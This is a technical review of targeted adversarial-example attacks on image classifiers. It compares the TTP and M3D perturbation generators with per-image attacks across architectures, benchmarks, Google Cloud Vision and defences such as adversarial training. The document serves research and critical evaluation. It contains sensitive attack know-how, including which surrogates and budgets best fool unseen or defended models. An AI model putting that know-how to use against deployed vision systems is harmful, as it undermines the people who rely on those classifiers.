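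M3D makes the estimate even less reliable because its generator is trained to reduce disagreement between the same two models used to measure it. In a related result from Rosenfeld and Garg, one version of their bound held in 98.9% of cases after ordinary training, but in only 75.0% after training that indirectly kept disagreement small.

### What the bound guarantees

M3D's results show that the true maximum disagreement can be far from zero. Its generators trained against VGG19-BN fail on 0.78% of images when tested on VGG19-BN and on 31.59% when tested on ResNet152. By the triangle inequality, these two models must disagree on at least 30.81% of the changed images. If H contains both models, the bound therefore can't guarantee a success rate above 68.41% on any member of H, however well the two surrogates agree.

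If an attacker knew that the largest disagreement over a set of models was small, the bound would guarantee that the attack works on every model in the set. But M3D provides neither the largest disagreement nor an upper limit on it. When the attack succeeds against the surrogate on every image, the unseen model's error is exactly its disagreement with the surrogate, so the inequality nearly restates the problem. The bound reasonably motivates M3D, but the evidence that M3D works has to come from experiments.

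### Gains over TTP

Anqi Zhao's team used TTP's generator architecture, blur, augmentations and perturbation budget of 16, and took the TTP figures from Naseer and colleagues. The table shows targeted success rates for TTP, then M3D, on ordinary ImageNet models. WRN-50-2 is a ResNet with wider layers.

| Unseen model | VGG19-BN surrogate | DenseNet121 surrogate | ResNet50 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
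| VGG19-BN | – | 58.90% → 92.73% | 78.15% → 92.41% |
| DenseNet121 | 45.77% → 79.46% | – | 81.64% → 94.39% |
| ResNet50 | 45.87% → 81.91% | 68.72% → 94.23% | – |
| ResNet152 | 27.18% → 68.41% | 57.11% → 90.06% | 80.56% → 93.85% |
| WRN-50-2 | 32.63% → 68.43% | 56.80% → 90.75% | 78.25% → 93.87% |
| **Average** | **37.9% → 74.6%** | **60.4% → 91.9%** | **79.7% → 93.6%** |

M3D leads in all 12 pairings. It also beats TTP on Google Cloud Vision and on models trained for robustness. The paper implies that the figures are averages over 1,000 target classes, but the code page offers generators for only the ten classes that TTP used, so the figures probably cover those ten.

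Anqi Zhao's team notes that the improvement is especially large when the surrogate and the unseen model differ a lot, as with VGG19-BN and ResNet152. This is true in percentage points, but TTP also had the most room to improve there. Proportionally, the average failure rate falls most with DenseNet121 as the surrogate, by a factor of about 4.9, compared with 3.2 for ResNet50 and 2.4 for VGG19-BN.

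An independent test by Wang and colleagues supports the ranking. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, M3D averaged 61.9% on seven unseen models without defences, and TTP averaged 36.6%. Both averages are lower than in the original papers, partly because their test included vision transformers.

On four unseen models, Anqi Zhao's team found that TTP and M3D made images lose their original label about equally often. M3D's advantage therefore seems to be that more of its images are classified as the target class. Many of TTP's failures must be images that an unseen model assigns to some third class.

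M3D still needs a separate generator for each target class. According to Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) in *S4ST*, training each one takes about 10 hours and 50,000 images, so covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take more than a year of continuous training. Their per-image attack needs no training data and, by their measurements, transfers better than M3D. It optimises each image over 900 steps, using randomly rescaled copies of it. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024), an earlier account of the attack, also found that it transfers better than M3D, in a test on ten target classes with the pretrained M3D generators. So M3D is a large improvement on TTP, but its results don't show that good targeted transfer requires a generator.

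### Which part of M3D helps

The ablation compares three set-ups, all using ResNet50 surrogates: one fixed surrogate, two surrogates that keep training on clean images, and two that also train to disagree. The unseen models include a ResNet50 trained only on stylised images.

| Surrogates | VGG19-BN | DenseNet121 | ResNet152 | WRN-50-2 | Stylised ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed | 71.26% | 81.73% | 78.36% | 78.88% | 24.18% |
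| Two trainable | 76.86% | 85.07% | 79.51% | 80.19% | 31.48% |
| Two trained to disagree | **92.41%** | **94.39%** | **93.85%** | **93.87%** | **65.36%** |

On the four ordinary models, replacing one fixed surrogate with two trainable ones adds 2.9 points on average, and training them to disagree adds another 13.2. On the stylised model, the same steps add 7.3 and 33.9 points. Training the surrogates to disagree helps more, and the gain is consistent across all five models.

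With one fixed surrogate, M3D reduces to cross-entropy on the target label. It still averages 77.6% on the ordinary models, close to TTP's 79.7%, which weakens the case that TTP transfers well because it matches target-class images.

Anqi Zhao's team attributes the first improvement to using an ensemble of surrogates. But that step changes both the number of surrogates and whether they keep training. The two surrogates start out almost identical, so they are a very weak ensemble. The generator may benefit more from training against slightly different weights at every step, which would also happen with one trainable surrogate. A run with one trainable surrogate and a run with two fixed ones would separate the two effects.

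The second improvement also has two possible sources, because the discrepancy loss trains both the surrogates and the generator. For the generator, it is largely redundant. If both surrogates are nearly certain of the target class, they must also agree with each other. More precisely, the triangle inequality gives

L_d ≤ 2 L_a

so reducing the attack loss far enough also removes the discrepancy. The surrogates' side is different, because nothing else in M3D trains them to respond differently to changed images. To disagree, at least one of them has to move away from the target class, and this makes the generator's task harder. M3D may therefore work mainly because its surrogates resist the generator, much as in adversarial training, where a classifier trains on attacks against itself. Removing L_d from the generator's loss alone would test this cheaply. If the success rate stayed near 93%,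 the min–max argument about reducing the largest disagreement would be a poor explanation of the result.

Surrogates that resist the generator could also help with the shrinking gradient of cross-entropy, because they can lower the target probability again after the generator has raised it. They can't always do so, because their own gradient shrinks too. When both surrogates give the target a probability of 0.999, the discrepancy changes by only about 0.002 for each unit of change in a target logit. Plotting the attack loss over training would show whether the surrogates usually bring the target probability back down or the generator keeps it high.

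Later theory also suggests some benefit from disagreement. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) splits the transfer error of an attack on several models into one part that depends on how effectively the attack fools them and another that depends on how diverse they are. It recommends strong and diverse surrogates, but finds a trade-off between the two. M3D creates diversity through training rather than by choosing different architectures. Its ablation doesn't test a pair of fixed models with different architectures, such as ResNet50 and DenseNet121, so it's unclear whether M3D beats such a pair.

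### Classifying the perturbation alone

If a generator adds features of the target class, a classifier might recognise them without the original photograph. Yang, Dong and colleagues tested this with their conditional generator, C-GSP, in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* (2021). They rescaled each perturbation linearly from its range of −16 to 16 to the full pixel range of 0 to 255. Classifiers, including ones not used in training, assigned the resulting picture to the target class with high confidence. Perturbations from a per-image attack behaved like noise.

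Anqi Zhao's team repeated the test with TTP and M3D, using the ten usual classes. In each round, one class was the target and the 450 test images came from the other nine. The table gives the share of scaled perturbations that each model assigned to the target class, first for TTP and then for M3D.

| Surrogate | Tested on VGG19-BN | Tested on DenseNet121 | Tested on ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19-BN | 75.11% → 78.78% | 9.36% → 28.18% | 10.58% → 17.62% |
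| DenseNet121 | 19.44% → 42.53% | 58.58% → 69.98% | 16.20% → 31.56% |
| ResNet50 | 25.02% → 45.62% | 33.96% → 53.73% | 40.69% → 54.56% |

TTP averages 19.1% and M3D averages 36.5% across the six pairings with an unseen model. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so both generators produce patterns that other networks associate with the target class. More models associate M3D's patterns with that class, which is consistent with its better transfer.

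These class-like patterns don't depend on TTP's way of comparing outputs, since C-GSP and M3D produce them too, and both train their generators with cross-entropy to a label. The more likely common cause is that one set of weights has to work on many different images, though the difference from per-image attacks could also come from how long each attack runs.

Class-like patterns also can't account for all of the transfer. M3D's changed images from VGG19-BN succeeded 81.44% of the time on ResNet50 in the same setting, but the perturbations alone succeeded only 17.62% of the time. For at least 63.8% of the images, the attack worked even though ResNet50 didn't classify the isolated perturbation as the target class. Part of this gap may come from the test, which multiplies the perturbation's contrast by about eight and puts it on a grey background. Both changes may affect how a network responds.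 Adding each perturbation to a different photograph at its original strength would better test whether the pattern alone is enough to produce the target classification.

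## Transfer to unseen architectures

Each generator is trained for one target class, so a success rate for TTP or M3D is an average over several generators and many images. The rate therefore depends on which classes and images the testers choose. Naseer and colleagues set up three test protocols for TTP, and Anqi Zhao's team used two of them for M3D.

### Three test protocols

All three protocols use the ImageNet validation set, which has 50 photographs of each class:

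- 10 targets, subset of source classes: for each target, the generator changes the 450 photographs of the other nine target classes, which makes 4,500 attacks in total.
- 10 targets, all source classes: for each target, it changes the 49,950 photographs of the other 999 classes, which makes 499,500 attacks.
- 100 targets, all source classes: the same with 100 target classes, which makes almost 5 million attacks.

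The ten classes come from Inkawhich and colleagues. Naseer and colleagues chose 100 classes by splitting the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 100 groups of ten and taking one from each group. Their list includes the usual ten, so 90 are new.

Each protocol gives one average per pair of models, which hides large differences between target classes. Captions in the TTP paper give separate rates for six of the new classes when transferring from ResNet50 to DenseNet121, ranging from 49.59% for rapeseed to 95.20% for lipstick. The averages also hide differences between source classes, such as whether a photograph of a beagle is more easily misclassified as a French bulldog than one of a teapot. Because each target has only one generator, the averages also don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

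Testing more target classes would improve the precision of these averages more than testing more images. With 49,950 images, the random choice of images changes a rate by only about 0.2 points, but the ten classes' rates for transfer from ResNet50 to VGG16 have a standard deviation of about 12 points. A ten-class average therefore estimates the average over all ImageNet classes with a standard error of about 4 points. The standard error would be about 1 point with 100 classes and about 7 points with the three classes used for TTAA.

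TTP's rates differ by only 0.9 to 2.9 points between the test with all source classes and the one with a subset, although Naseer and colleagues describe the first as more challenging. The subset is mainly useful for comparison with Inkawhich and colleagues, whose attack on several layers reached 48.3% from ResNet50 to DenseNet121. TTP reached 84.42%, though the earlier attack ran for only 10 steps per image.

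### TTP's results in 2021

With ten targets and all source classes, TTP trained against ResNet50 succeeded on 78.15% of images when tested on VGG19-BN and 81.64% on DenseNet121. When trained against VGG19-BN and tested on WRN-50-2, it succeeded on 32.63%, compared with 8.35% for CDA and 2.01% for Po-TRIP, the best per-image attack in that test.

The abstract of the TTP paper highlights the WRN-50-2 result as a fourfold improvement over earlier generators and a sixteenfold improvement over per-image attacks. These ratios are large partly because the older methods did very badly with VGG19-BN as the surrogate. With ResNet50 as the surrogate, TTP's success rates are only 1.1 to 1.2 times CDA's.

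The 100-target test changes this comparison. The table shows success rates with ResNet50 as the surrogate.

| Unseen model | CDA, 10 targets | CDA, 100 targets | TTP, 10 targets | TTP, 100 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19-BN | 64.58% | 53.41% | 78.15% | 69.55% |
| DenseNet121 | 73.57% | 60.34% | 81.64% | 77.48% |
| ResNet152 | 70.30% | 57.67% | 80.56% | 75.74% |
| WRN-50-2 | 69.27% | 51.23% | 78.25% | 74.61% |
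| **Average** | **69.4%** | **55.7%** | **79.7%** | **74.3%** |

Both methods do worse on 100 target classes than on the usual ten, so the ten are easier than average and testing only on them overestimates how well the methods transfer. It also underestimates TTP's lead over CDA, which grows from 10 points to 19 on 100 classes because CDA loses about 14 points and TTP only 5. The 100-class test is the best evidence for TTP in the 2021 paper because it covers the most classes.

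A larger perturbation budget hardly helps on these models. In the subset test, doubling the budget from 16 to 32 raised TTP's success rate from 79.0% to 81.4% on VGG19-BN and from 80.2% to 81.2% on WRN-50-2. Most of the remaining failures must have a cause other than a small budget, such as a pattern that the unseen model associates with another class.

### Architectural distance

Naseer and colleagues attribute many of their results to "model disparity", the difference in design between the surrogate and the unseen model. Among ResNets, they found that transfer gets harder as the difference in size grows. Perturbations from ResNet152 worked better on ResNet50 than on ResNet18, even though ResNet18 is the weaker classifier. They also note that ResNet50 and DenseNet121, which both have skip connections, transfer better to each other than to VGG19-BN.

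These effects vary a lot in size. With DenseNet121 as the surrogate, TTP did about 10 points better on ResNet50 than on VGG19-BN. With ResNet50 as the surrogate, it did only 3.5 points better on DenseNet121 than on VGG19-BN. With the same surrogate, it did about as well on WRN-50-2 (78.25%) as on VGG19-BN (78.15%), although WRN-50-2 is a ResNet50 with wider layers.

Transfer between two architectures also depends heavily on which one is the surrogate, even though the distance between them is the same in both directions. TTP succeeded on 78.15% of images from ResNet50 to VGG19-BN and on 45.87% from VGG19-BN to ResNet50. An attacker would therefore do better to pick a surrogate that transfers well in general, such as ResNet50, than to guess the unseen model's design and look for a close match.

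### Batch normalisation

Naseer and colleagues found that TTP transfers better to VGG networks with batch normalisation than to those without it. They conclude that batch normalisation makes a model more vulnerable to targeted attacks.

But the surrogates in this comparison were ResNets and DenseNets, which also use batch normalisation, so the result could instead mean that perturbations transfer better between models that both have it. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train generators against a surrogate without batch normalisation and test them on both kinds of VGG.

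The effect also doesn't appear in every comparison. From ResNet50, TTP averaged 78.8% on VGG16 and 78.15% on VGG19-BN. The VGG16 probably lacked batch normalisation, because its clean accuracy of 71.59% matches that of PyTorch's version without it. The two networks also differ in depth, so this comparison is only weak evidence against the claim.

### Several surrogates from one family

Naseer and colleagues also trained TTP against four surrogates at once, all from one family: VGG11, 13, 16 and 19 with batch normalisation; DenseNet121, 161, 169 and 201; or ResNet18, 50, 101 and 152. Some of the test models were also surrogates, so the results on them are white-box and don't measure transfer.

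| Tested on | Four VGGs | Four DenseNets | Four ResNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19-BN | 97.34% (white-box) | 76.96% | 90.43% |
| DenseNet121 | 71.41% | 96.25% (white-box) | 94.39% |
| ResNet50 | 71.68% | 88.81% | 96.67% (white-box) |
| ResNet152 | 50.78% | 83.48% | 95.48% (white-box) |
| WRN-50-2 | 48.03% | 81.85% | 92.63% |
| **Average gain over one surrogate, unseen models only** | **22.6 points** | **22.4 points** | **13.1 points** |

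TTP scored 80.56% on ResNet152 when ResNet50 was the only surrogate and ResNet152 was unseen. The rise to 95.48% comes from training on ResNet152 directly, so it isn't evidence of better transfer to unseen models. WRN-50-2 is still unseen, but it is closely related to the four ResNets.

The gains on unseen models are large. Naseer and colleagues suggest that models from one family rely on different evidence for the same class, so a generator trained against all of them learns a more general pattern. In their "snowmobile" example, the pattern learned from DenseNet121 emphasised the vehicle's blades, and the one from DenseNet169 emphasised pine trees in the background. This example is a single class judged by eye, but it fits the result for grey owl, where augmentation barely helped on VGG16 while replacing ResNet50 with the four ResNets raised the success rate from 56.7% to 85.1%.

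A gain of this size is possible with a single surrogate architecture, though. M3D trains two copies of one surrogate to produce different outputs. With ResNet50 surrogates, it did at least as well as TTP with four ResNets on VGG19-BN, DenseNet121 and WRN-50-2. With VGG19-BN surrogates, it averaged 74.6% on the four unseen models, compared with 60.5% for TTP with four VGGs.

### The 2026 benchmark

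Naseer and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and left vision transformers to future work. Wang and colleagues' February 2026 benchmark includes four convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences. It uses 1,000 ImageNet-style images, resized to 224×224, and a perturbation budget of 16. ResNet-50 is the usual surrogate.

Over all 13 models and defences, M3D averages 46.8% and TTP 29.9%. These averages are a poor measure of transfer to ordinary models because they include ResNet-50 itself and five defences, four of which stop nearly every targeted attack. The table therefore gives results for only the eight undefended models, and adds two per-image attacks, Everywhere Attack and L2T. Everywhere Attack optimises for the target class in many parts of the image at once. L2T, designed for untargeted attacks, learns which transformations to apply to the image during the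 attack.

| Model | TTP | M3D | Everywhere Attack | L2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.1% | 88.5% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| VGG-16 | 71.8% | 89.2% | 64.2% | 80.5% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 52.4% | 79.8% | 72.7% | 88.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8% | 59.0% | 44.5% | 79.4% |
| Visformer | 47.8% | 76.4% | 72.6% | 93.6% |
| Swin | 30.5% | 60.5% | 54.7% | 84.3% |
| PiT | 12.6% | 35.8% | 46.0% | 75.3% |
| ViT | 8.0% | 32.5% | 23.0% | 41.5% |
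| **Average without ResNet-50** | **36.6%** | **61.9%** | **54.0%** | **77.6%** |

TTP averaged 52.3% on the three unseen convolutional networks and 24.7% on the four transformers, while M3D averaged 76.0% and 51.3%. The two groups overlap, though, since TTP did better on Visformer, which combines convolution with attention, than on the purely convolutional Inception-v3. All four attacks did worst on ViT, which has the least in common with a convolutional network.

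Naseer and colleagues concluded in 2021 that generators were "far superior" to per-image attacks at targeted transfer. That is no longer true. L2T beats TTP on every model in the table and M3D on every model except VGG-16. (Wang and colleagues name Everywhere Attack as the best in its category on nearly all models, but by their own figures L2T is ahead on every undefended one.)

Wang and colleagues caution against comparing different categories of attack, because an attacker can often combine them. The attacks also differ in computation, since L2T needs hundreds of steps for each image and a trained generator needs one forward pass. For an attacker with few images and enough computing power, though, the per-image attack now looks like the better choice.

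### How the benchmark scored TTP

Each image in the benchmark's dataset has its own target label, but a TTP generator can't follow these labels because it always targets the same class. The benchmark's description of its settings doesn't explain how Wang and colleagues handled this. They could have trained a generator for every label, probably hundreds in total. More likely, they replaced the labels with one or a few fixed target classes for which Naseer and colleagues had already released generators. In that case, TTP and the per-image attacks targeted different classes, and the comparison is less exact than it appears in the table.

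Wang and colleagues' targeted results must count only predictions of the target class as successes, although the only success formula in the benchmark counts any wrong label. TTP scores 0.2% on their adversarially trained model, which is too low for that formula because the model misclassifies about 40% of images under even weak untargeted attacks.

TTP's 71.1% on ResNet-50 is more puzzling, because Naseer and colleagues report 97.02% on the same architecture. With 1,000 images, sampling error is about 1.4 points, far too small to explain the gap. Different target classes might explain some of it.

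The most likely explanation is a change of weights. Naseer and colleagues used a ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of 76.15%, which matches PyTorch's original weights. PyTorch later released ResNet-50 weights with an accuracy of about 81%, and Wang and colleagues recommend the updated versions. If they tested a generator trained against the old weights on a model with the new ones, their ResNet-50 result isn't white-box.

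Several details support this:

- Both TTP and M3D did slightly worse on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16. When Naseer and colleagues trained TTP on photographs against ResNet50 alone, it did 18 points better on ResNet50 than on VGG16.
- PyTorch has only one set of classification weights for VGG-16. There, TTP's success differs by only 7 points between the two papers (78.8% and 71.8%), compared with 26 points on ResNet-50.
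- In *TransferAttack* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the benchmark, TTP scored 96.2% on ResNet-18, apparently its surrogate. PyTorch has only one set of weights for ResNet-18 too.

Alternatively, Wang and colleagues may have retrained TTP against the new weights and found them harder to attack. In their tests, the per-image attack that raises the target logit reached only 57.2% on ResNet-50, even with full access to the model. But that was still much higher than its 22.8% on VGG-16. If TTP had been retrained, it should show a similar advantage on ResNet-50, and it doesn't. Running the released generators on both sets of ResNet-50 weights would settle the question without any training.

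If the weights did change, TTP lost about 26 points between two networks with identical architectures. The 2024 results suggest that this could be a general problem. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, TTP scored 62.4% on DenseNet-121 but only 19.6% on ResNet-101, which belongs to the same family as the surrogate. PyTorch has new weights for ResNet-101 but not for DenseNet-121. *TransferAttack* doesn't state which weights it used, but if it used the new ones where they exist, the way a model was trained may matter more than its architecture. The low success rates on the transformers may also not be due to attention layers alone, since transformers are usually trained differently from the older convolutional networks.

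### Running TTP again

Zhibo Wang's team trained and tested TTP again as a baseline for TTAA. From VGG-19 to ResNet-50, they measured a success rate of 28.76%, compared with the 45.87% that Naseer and colleagues report from VGG19-BN. Both used a budget of 16, but the tests differed in other ways:

- Zhibo Wang's team lists the surrogate as VGG-19, which in PyTorch has no batch normalisation.
- They averaged over three target classes instead of ten.
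- They tested on 10,000 images per target instead of 49,950.
- They trained for 60 epochs in batches of 64 at a learning rate of 0.001, if their general settings also applied to the baselines. Naseer and colleagues report 20 epochs at 0.0001.

An unlucky training run probably doesn't explain the result, because a second set of TTP generators, trained on paintings, reached 28.02% on the same pair of models. The missing batch normalisation is a plausible cause, but it can't have made VGG-19 a worse surrogate for every method, since CDA rose from 16.22% in the old test to 25.41% in the new one.

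The table compares the two sets of results more broadly. Each figure is an average over the three unseen models that both teams tested, counting VGG-19 with and without batch normalisation as the same model.

| Surrogate | CDA, Naseer and colleagues | TTP, Naseer and colleagues | CDA, Zhibo Wang's team | TTP, Zhibo Wang's team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 12.7% | 39.6% | 29.4% | 33.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 69.5% | 80.1% | 67.4% | 73.3% |
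| DenseNet-121 | 47.1% | 61.6% | 43.9% | 64.5% |

TTP beats CDA with all three surrogates in both papers, which is good evidence that it is the better method, but the size of its lead is much less certain. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the lead shrinks from 27 points in one paper to less than 5 in the other, so the fourfold improvement reported in TTP's abstract depends heavily on the set-up. With DenseNet-121, the lead grows from 15 points to 21.

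Most of the differences between the two evaluations disappear when the target classes are grey owl, goose and French bulldog and the perturbations transfer from ResNet-50 to VGG-16. Naseer and colleagues report an average success rate of 68.2% for TTP in this setting, and Zhibo Wang's team measured 76.54%. Because the team's figure is higher here, its low figure for VGG-19 isn't part of a general tendency to underrate TTP.

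The two papers' figures for TTP differ by an average of 7.5 points across the nine pairings behind the table, and neither paper's figures are consistently higher. A gap of that size between two methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better if their figures come from different papers. This applies to the comparison between M3D and TTP, because Anqi Zhao's team copied the TTP results. But M3D leads by 13 to 41 points, and Wang and colleagues found the same ranking when they tested both.

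### Google Cloud Vision

In nearly all of these tests, the surrogate and the unseen model learned from the same ImageNet photographs and 1,000 labels. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap* calls the assumption of such overlap a "glaring weakness" of research on transfer attacks, since a real attacker may not know what data a model was trained on. *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* (2025) similarly objects that even when generators are trained on images from another domain, their loss still depends on a classifier trained on the supposedly unknown dataset.

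Google Cloud Vision is a more realistic test because it has its own labels and an attacker doesn't know its training data. Anqi Zhao's team submitted 100 perturbed images per class from TTP and from M3D, both trained against ResNet50. An attack counted as successful if the target or a similar label was among the service's top ten labels, as in the test of the pattern-injection generator.

| Target class | TTP | M3D |
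|---|---|---|
| Grey owl | 0% | 24% |
| Goose | 4% | 37% |
| Bulldog | 25% | 61% |
| Parachute | 4% | 23% |
| Street sign | 26% | 47% |
| **Average** | **11.8%** | **38.4%** |

M3D did better on all five classes, but this scoring is much more generous than in the other tests. An attack could succeed with the target label tenth on the list, below correct labels for the original picture. (The paper's caption describes the results as top-1 accuracy, which contradicts the text.) Some of the accepted labels are also very broad, such as "dog" for bulldog and "signage" for street sign.

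The test also has no baseline from unaltered images. Nearly 120 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are dog breeds, so if the test images came evenly from the other classes, about 12 in every 100 already showed a dog. That could account for around half of TTP's 25% on "bulldog", one of its two best results. "Signage", the other, may have a similar problem, since shops, buses and streets often have signs.

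Owls, geese and parachutes are much rarer in ImageNet, so their baselines should be close to zero. On these three classes, TTP averages 2.7% and M3D 28.0%. With 100 images per class, each rate could be off by up to 10 points. M3D's results are still too high to be due to chance, but a few misidentified images could explain TTP's. On ImageNet classifiers, M3D generators trained against the same surrogate made the target class the top label for more than 92% of images.

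## Transfer to defended models

Papers on perturbation generators use the word "defence" both for ways of training a classifier and for methods that clean an image before the classifier processes it. At a perturbation budget of 16, TTP's success rate is 87.40% on one "robust" ResNet50 and 0.56% on another, so a result on a defended model means little without details of the defence.

### The defences and their costs

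AugMix blends several randomly altered versions of each training photograph. It helps a classifier cope with natural corruptions such as fog or camera noise, but it wasn't designed to defend against attacks. In tests by Naseer and colleagues, AugMix raised ResNet50's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images labelled correctly, from 76.15% to 77.53%.

Training on stylised images, whose textures come from artworks, makes the classifier rely more on shape. A ResNet50 trained only on stylised images has a clean accuracy of 60.18%. Adding ordinary photographs to the training set raises it to 74.59%.

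Adversarial training is meant to stop attackers. For each training image x with label y, an attack inside the training loop looks for the small change δ that most increases the loss, and the classifier then learns from the changed image:

minimise E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ]

Here ε is the training budget, which limits the change in the same way as an attack's perturbation budget. A larger ε usually increases protection and reduces clean accuracy.

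Cleaning methods leave the classifier's weights unchanged. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and a median blur replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels around it. NRP (Neural Representation Purifier), which Naseer and colleagues had built a year earlier, is a network that restores an image so that its deep features match those of the clean original. On VGG19-BN, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, JPEG at quality 50 lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 7 points, a 5×5 median blur by 13 to 20, and NRP by only 2 to 3. Diffusion purification adds random noise to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model.

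### Seven defended versions of ResNet50

Naseer and colleagues trained TTP against an ordinary ResNet50 and, separately, against four ordinary ResNets at once, then used it to attack seven defended ResNet50s. Anqi Zhao's team ran the same test with M3D. Each entry in the table gives the targeted success rate at a budget of 16, then at 32. The ℓ∞ budgets limit the change to any one pixel value, and the ℓ2 budgets limit the Euclidean length of the whole change.

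| Training of the attacked ResNet50 | Clean accuracy | TTP | TTP, four ResNets | M3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.53% | 73.09% → 78.66% | 88.79% → 89.96% | 90.09% → 94.26% |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 74.59% | 87.40% → 91.27% | 92.96% → 94.15% | 95.57% → 97.53% |
| Stylised images only | 60.18% | 30.17% → 41.52% | 57.75% → 70.70% | 65.36% → 81.71% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2, ε = 0.1 | 74.78% | 45.40% → 75.97% | 74.95% → 90.42% | 67.13% → 92.19% |
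| Adversarial, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 73.16% | 1.99% → 30.94% | 7.62% → 58.25% | 4.10% → 44.48% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, ε = 0.5 | 73.73% | 4.63% → 46.82% | 14.23% → 70.22% | 7.82% → 65.20% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, ε = 1 | 72.05% | 0.56% → 16.35% | 1.24% → 34.21% | 0.85% → 22.84% |

AugMix and mixed stylised training barely defend against TTP, which does better on the mixed stylised model than on an ordinary DenseNet121 (81.64%). But the attacked models have the same architecture as the surrogate, which probably makes them easier targets than a defended model with a different architecture.

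Training only on stylised images protects a model better than mixed training, but lowers clean accuracy by 16 points. This difference in protection suggests that TTP's patterns work largely through texture, because the stylised-only model probably learned little about the textures of real geese or fire trucks. TTP's result also holds beyond the usual ten target classes. In the test with 100 classes, it succeeded on 31.0% of images against a stylised model, compared with 7.1% for GAP and 7.6% for CDA.

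Adversarial training is a much more effective defense. Against the ℓ∞ model with ε = 1, TTP succeeds on about 1 in 180 images at a perturbation budget of 16. Per-image attacks do no better against adversarially trained models. None of the eight attacks that Naseer and colleagues tried on the model with ε = 0.5 succeeded on more than 0.6% of images.

Doubling the perturbation budget from 16 to 32 matters far more on defended models than on four ordinary models, where it added only 1 to 5 points. On the ℓ∞ model with ε = 0.5, it raises TTP's success rate tenfold. The perturbations therefore still push images towards the target class on these models, but they are too weak at a budget of 16. The drawback for the attacker is that a person can see the change more easily at 32.

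M3D's images are robust to AugMix and stylised training but not to adversarial training at a budget of 16, although Anqi Zhao's team concludes that they are robust to "popular defense mechanisms". The team reports a 21.73-point improvement over TTP on adversarially trained models, but that figure is for only the weakest of the four, the ℓ2 model with ε = 0.1. On the other three, M3D improves on TTP by 0.3 to 3.2 points.

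The M3D paper also leaves out TTP's results with four surrogates, which are better than M3D's in seven of the eight comparisons on adversarially trained models. M3D does better on the other three models at both budgets. M3D trains with two copies of one architecture, so TTP's four different ResNets may provide variety that M3D's training lacks. Running M3D with surrogates of different designs would test this.

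### How small the training budgets are

The TTP paper gives the training budgets as 0.5 and 1 without units. The models come from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), where the two smallest ℓ∞ budgets are 0.5/255 and 1/255. The ResNet-50s trained with those budgets have clean accuracies of 73.73% and 72.05%, exactly as reported in the TTP paper. The training budgets are therefore 0.5 and 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, and the attack's budget of 16 is 32 times the first and 16 times the second.

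The ℓ2 budgets are even smaller by comparison. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, and a perturbation that changes each of them by 16/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 24, roughly 240 times the training budget of 0.1 and 49 times the budget of 0.5.

Research on robust classifiers more often uses ℓ∞ budgets of 4 or 8. Salman and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s at those budgets, with clean accuracies of 63.86% and 54.53%, compared with 75.80% for their ordinary model. The "transfer" in their title means reusing a trained network for other tasks, and they were studying this rather than trying to build secure classifiers. They found that slightly robust networks are often better for such reuse.

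Training against changes of half a step blocks most attacks of 16 steps, but the model almost certainly isn't robust to 16 steps in general. An attacker with its weights could probably fool it nearly every time. A likely explanation is that even light adversarial training changes which features a classifier relies on, so a generator trained against an ordinary surrogate produces features that have little effect on the defended model.

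Results for per-image attacks support this explanation. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) made targeted images with ResNet50 surrogates that had some adversarial training. As the surrogate's robustness increased, the images transferred substantially better to adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with ε = 3. The low rates in the table are therefore not an upper limit for targeted transfer, because all of TTP's and M3D's generators in these tests were trained against ordinary surrogates. Salman and colleagues have released their robust networks, so someone could train TTP against one of them without changing anything else.

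### Cleaning the input

Naseer and colleagues also tested four input-cleaning methods on VGG19-BN and DenseNet121, which they attacked with generators trained against ResNet50. The methods were JPEG, a version of JPEG redesigned for neural networks, median blur and NRP. TTP outperformed GAP and CDA against all four, but the paper shows the success rates only in charts.

Ordinary JPEG protected least. This fits TTP's design, because JPEG mainly removes fine detail and TTP already blurs most of that out of the generator's output. NRP protected best at a budget of 16, but became much less effective as the budget grew. At 32, the median blur protected best, though it lowers clean accuracy by up to 20 points, which would be hard to justify in practice.

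A caption in the TTP paper calls the cleaning methods, including NRP, "broken", but the paper's text supports this for NRP mainly at the larger perturbation budgets.

### TTAA's adversarially trained models

Zhibo Wang's team reports a very different result for adversarial training. They trained TTP and TTAA on paintings with a budget of 16, attacked both ordinary and adversarially trained models, and averaged the results over three target classes.

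| Surrogate → attacked model | TTP, ordinary | TTP, adversarially trained | TTAA, ordinary | TTAA, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 → ResNet-50 | 28.02% | 26.97% | 32.63% | 30.75% |
| VGG-19 → DenseNet-121 | 42.54% | 37.12% | 39.12% | 37.45% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-19 | 60.11% | 56.42% | 66.62% | 63.78% |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 74.05% | 72.09% | 81.02% | 75.41% |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-19 | 63.04% | 62.75% | 71.30% | 68.32% |
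| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 51.74% | 45.71% | 65.23% | 57.23% |
| **Average** | **53.3%** | **50.2%** | **59.3%** | **55.5%** |

Adversarial training lowers TTP's average by 3.1 points and TTAA's by 3.8. The team concludes that TTAA can evade adversarial training "with only about a 3% drop".

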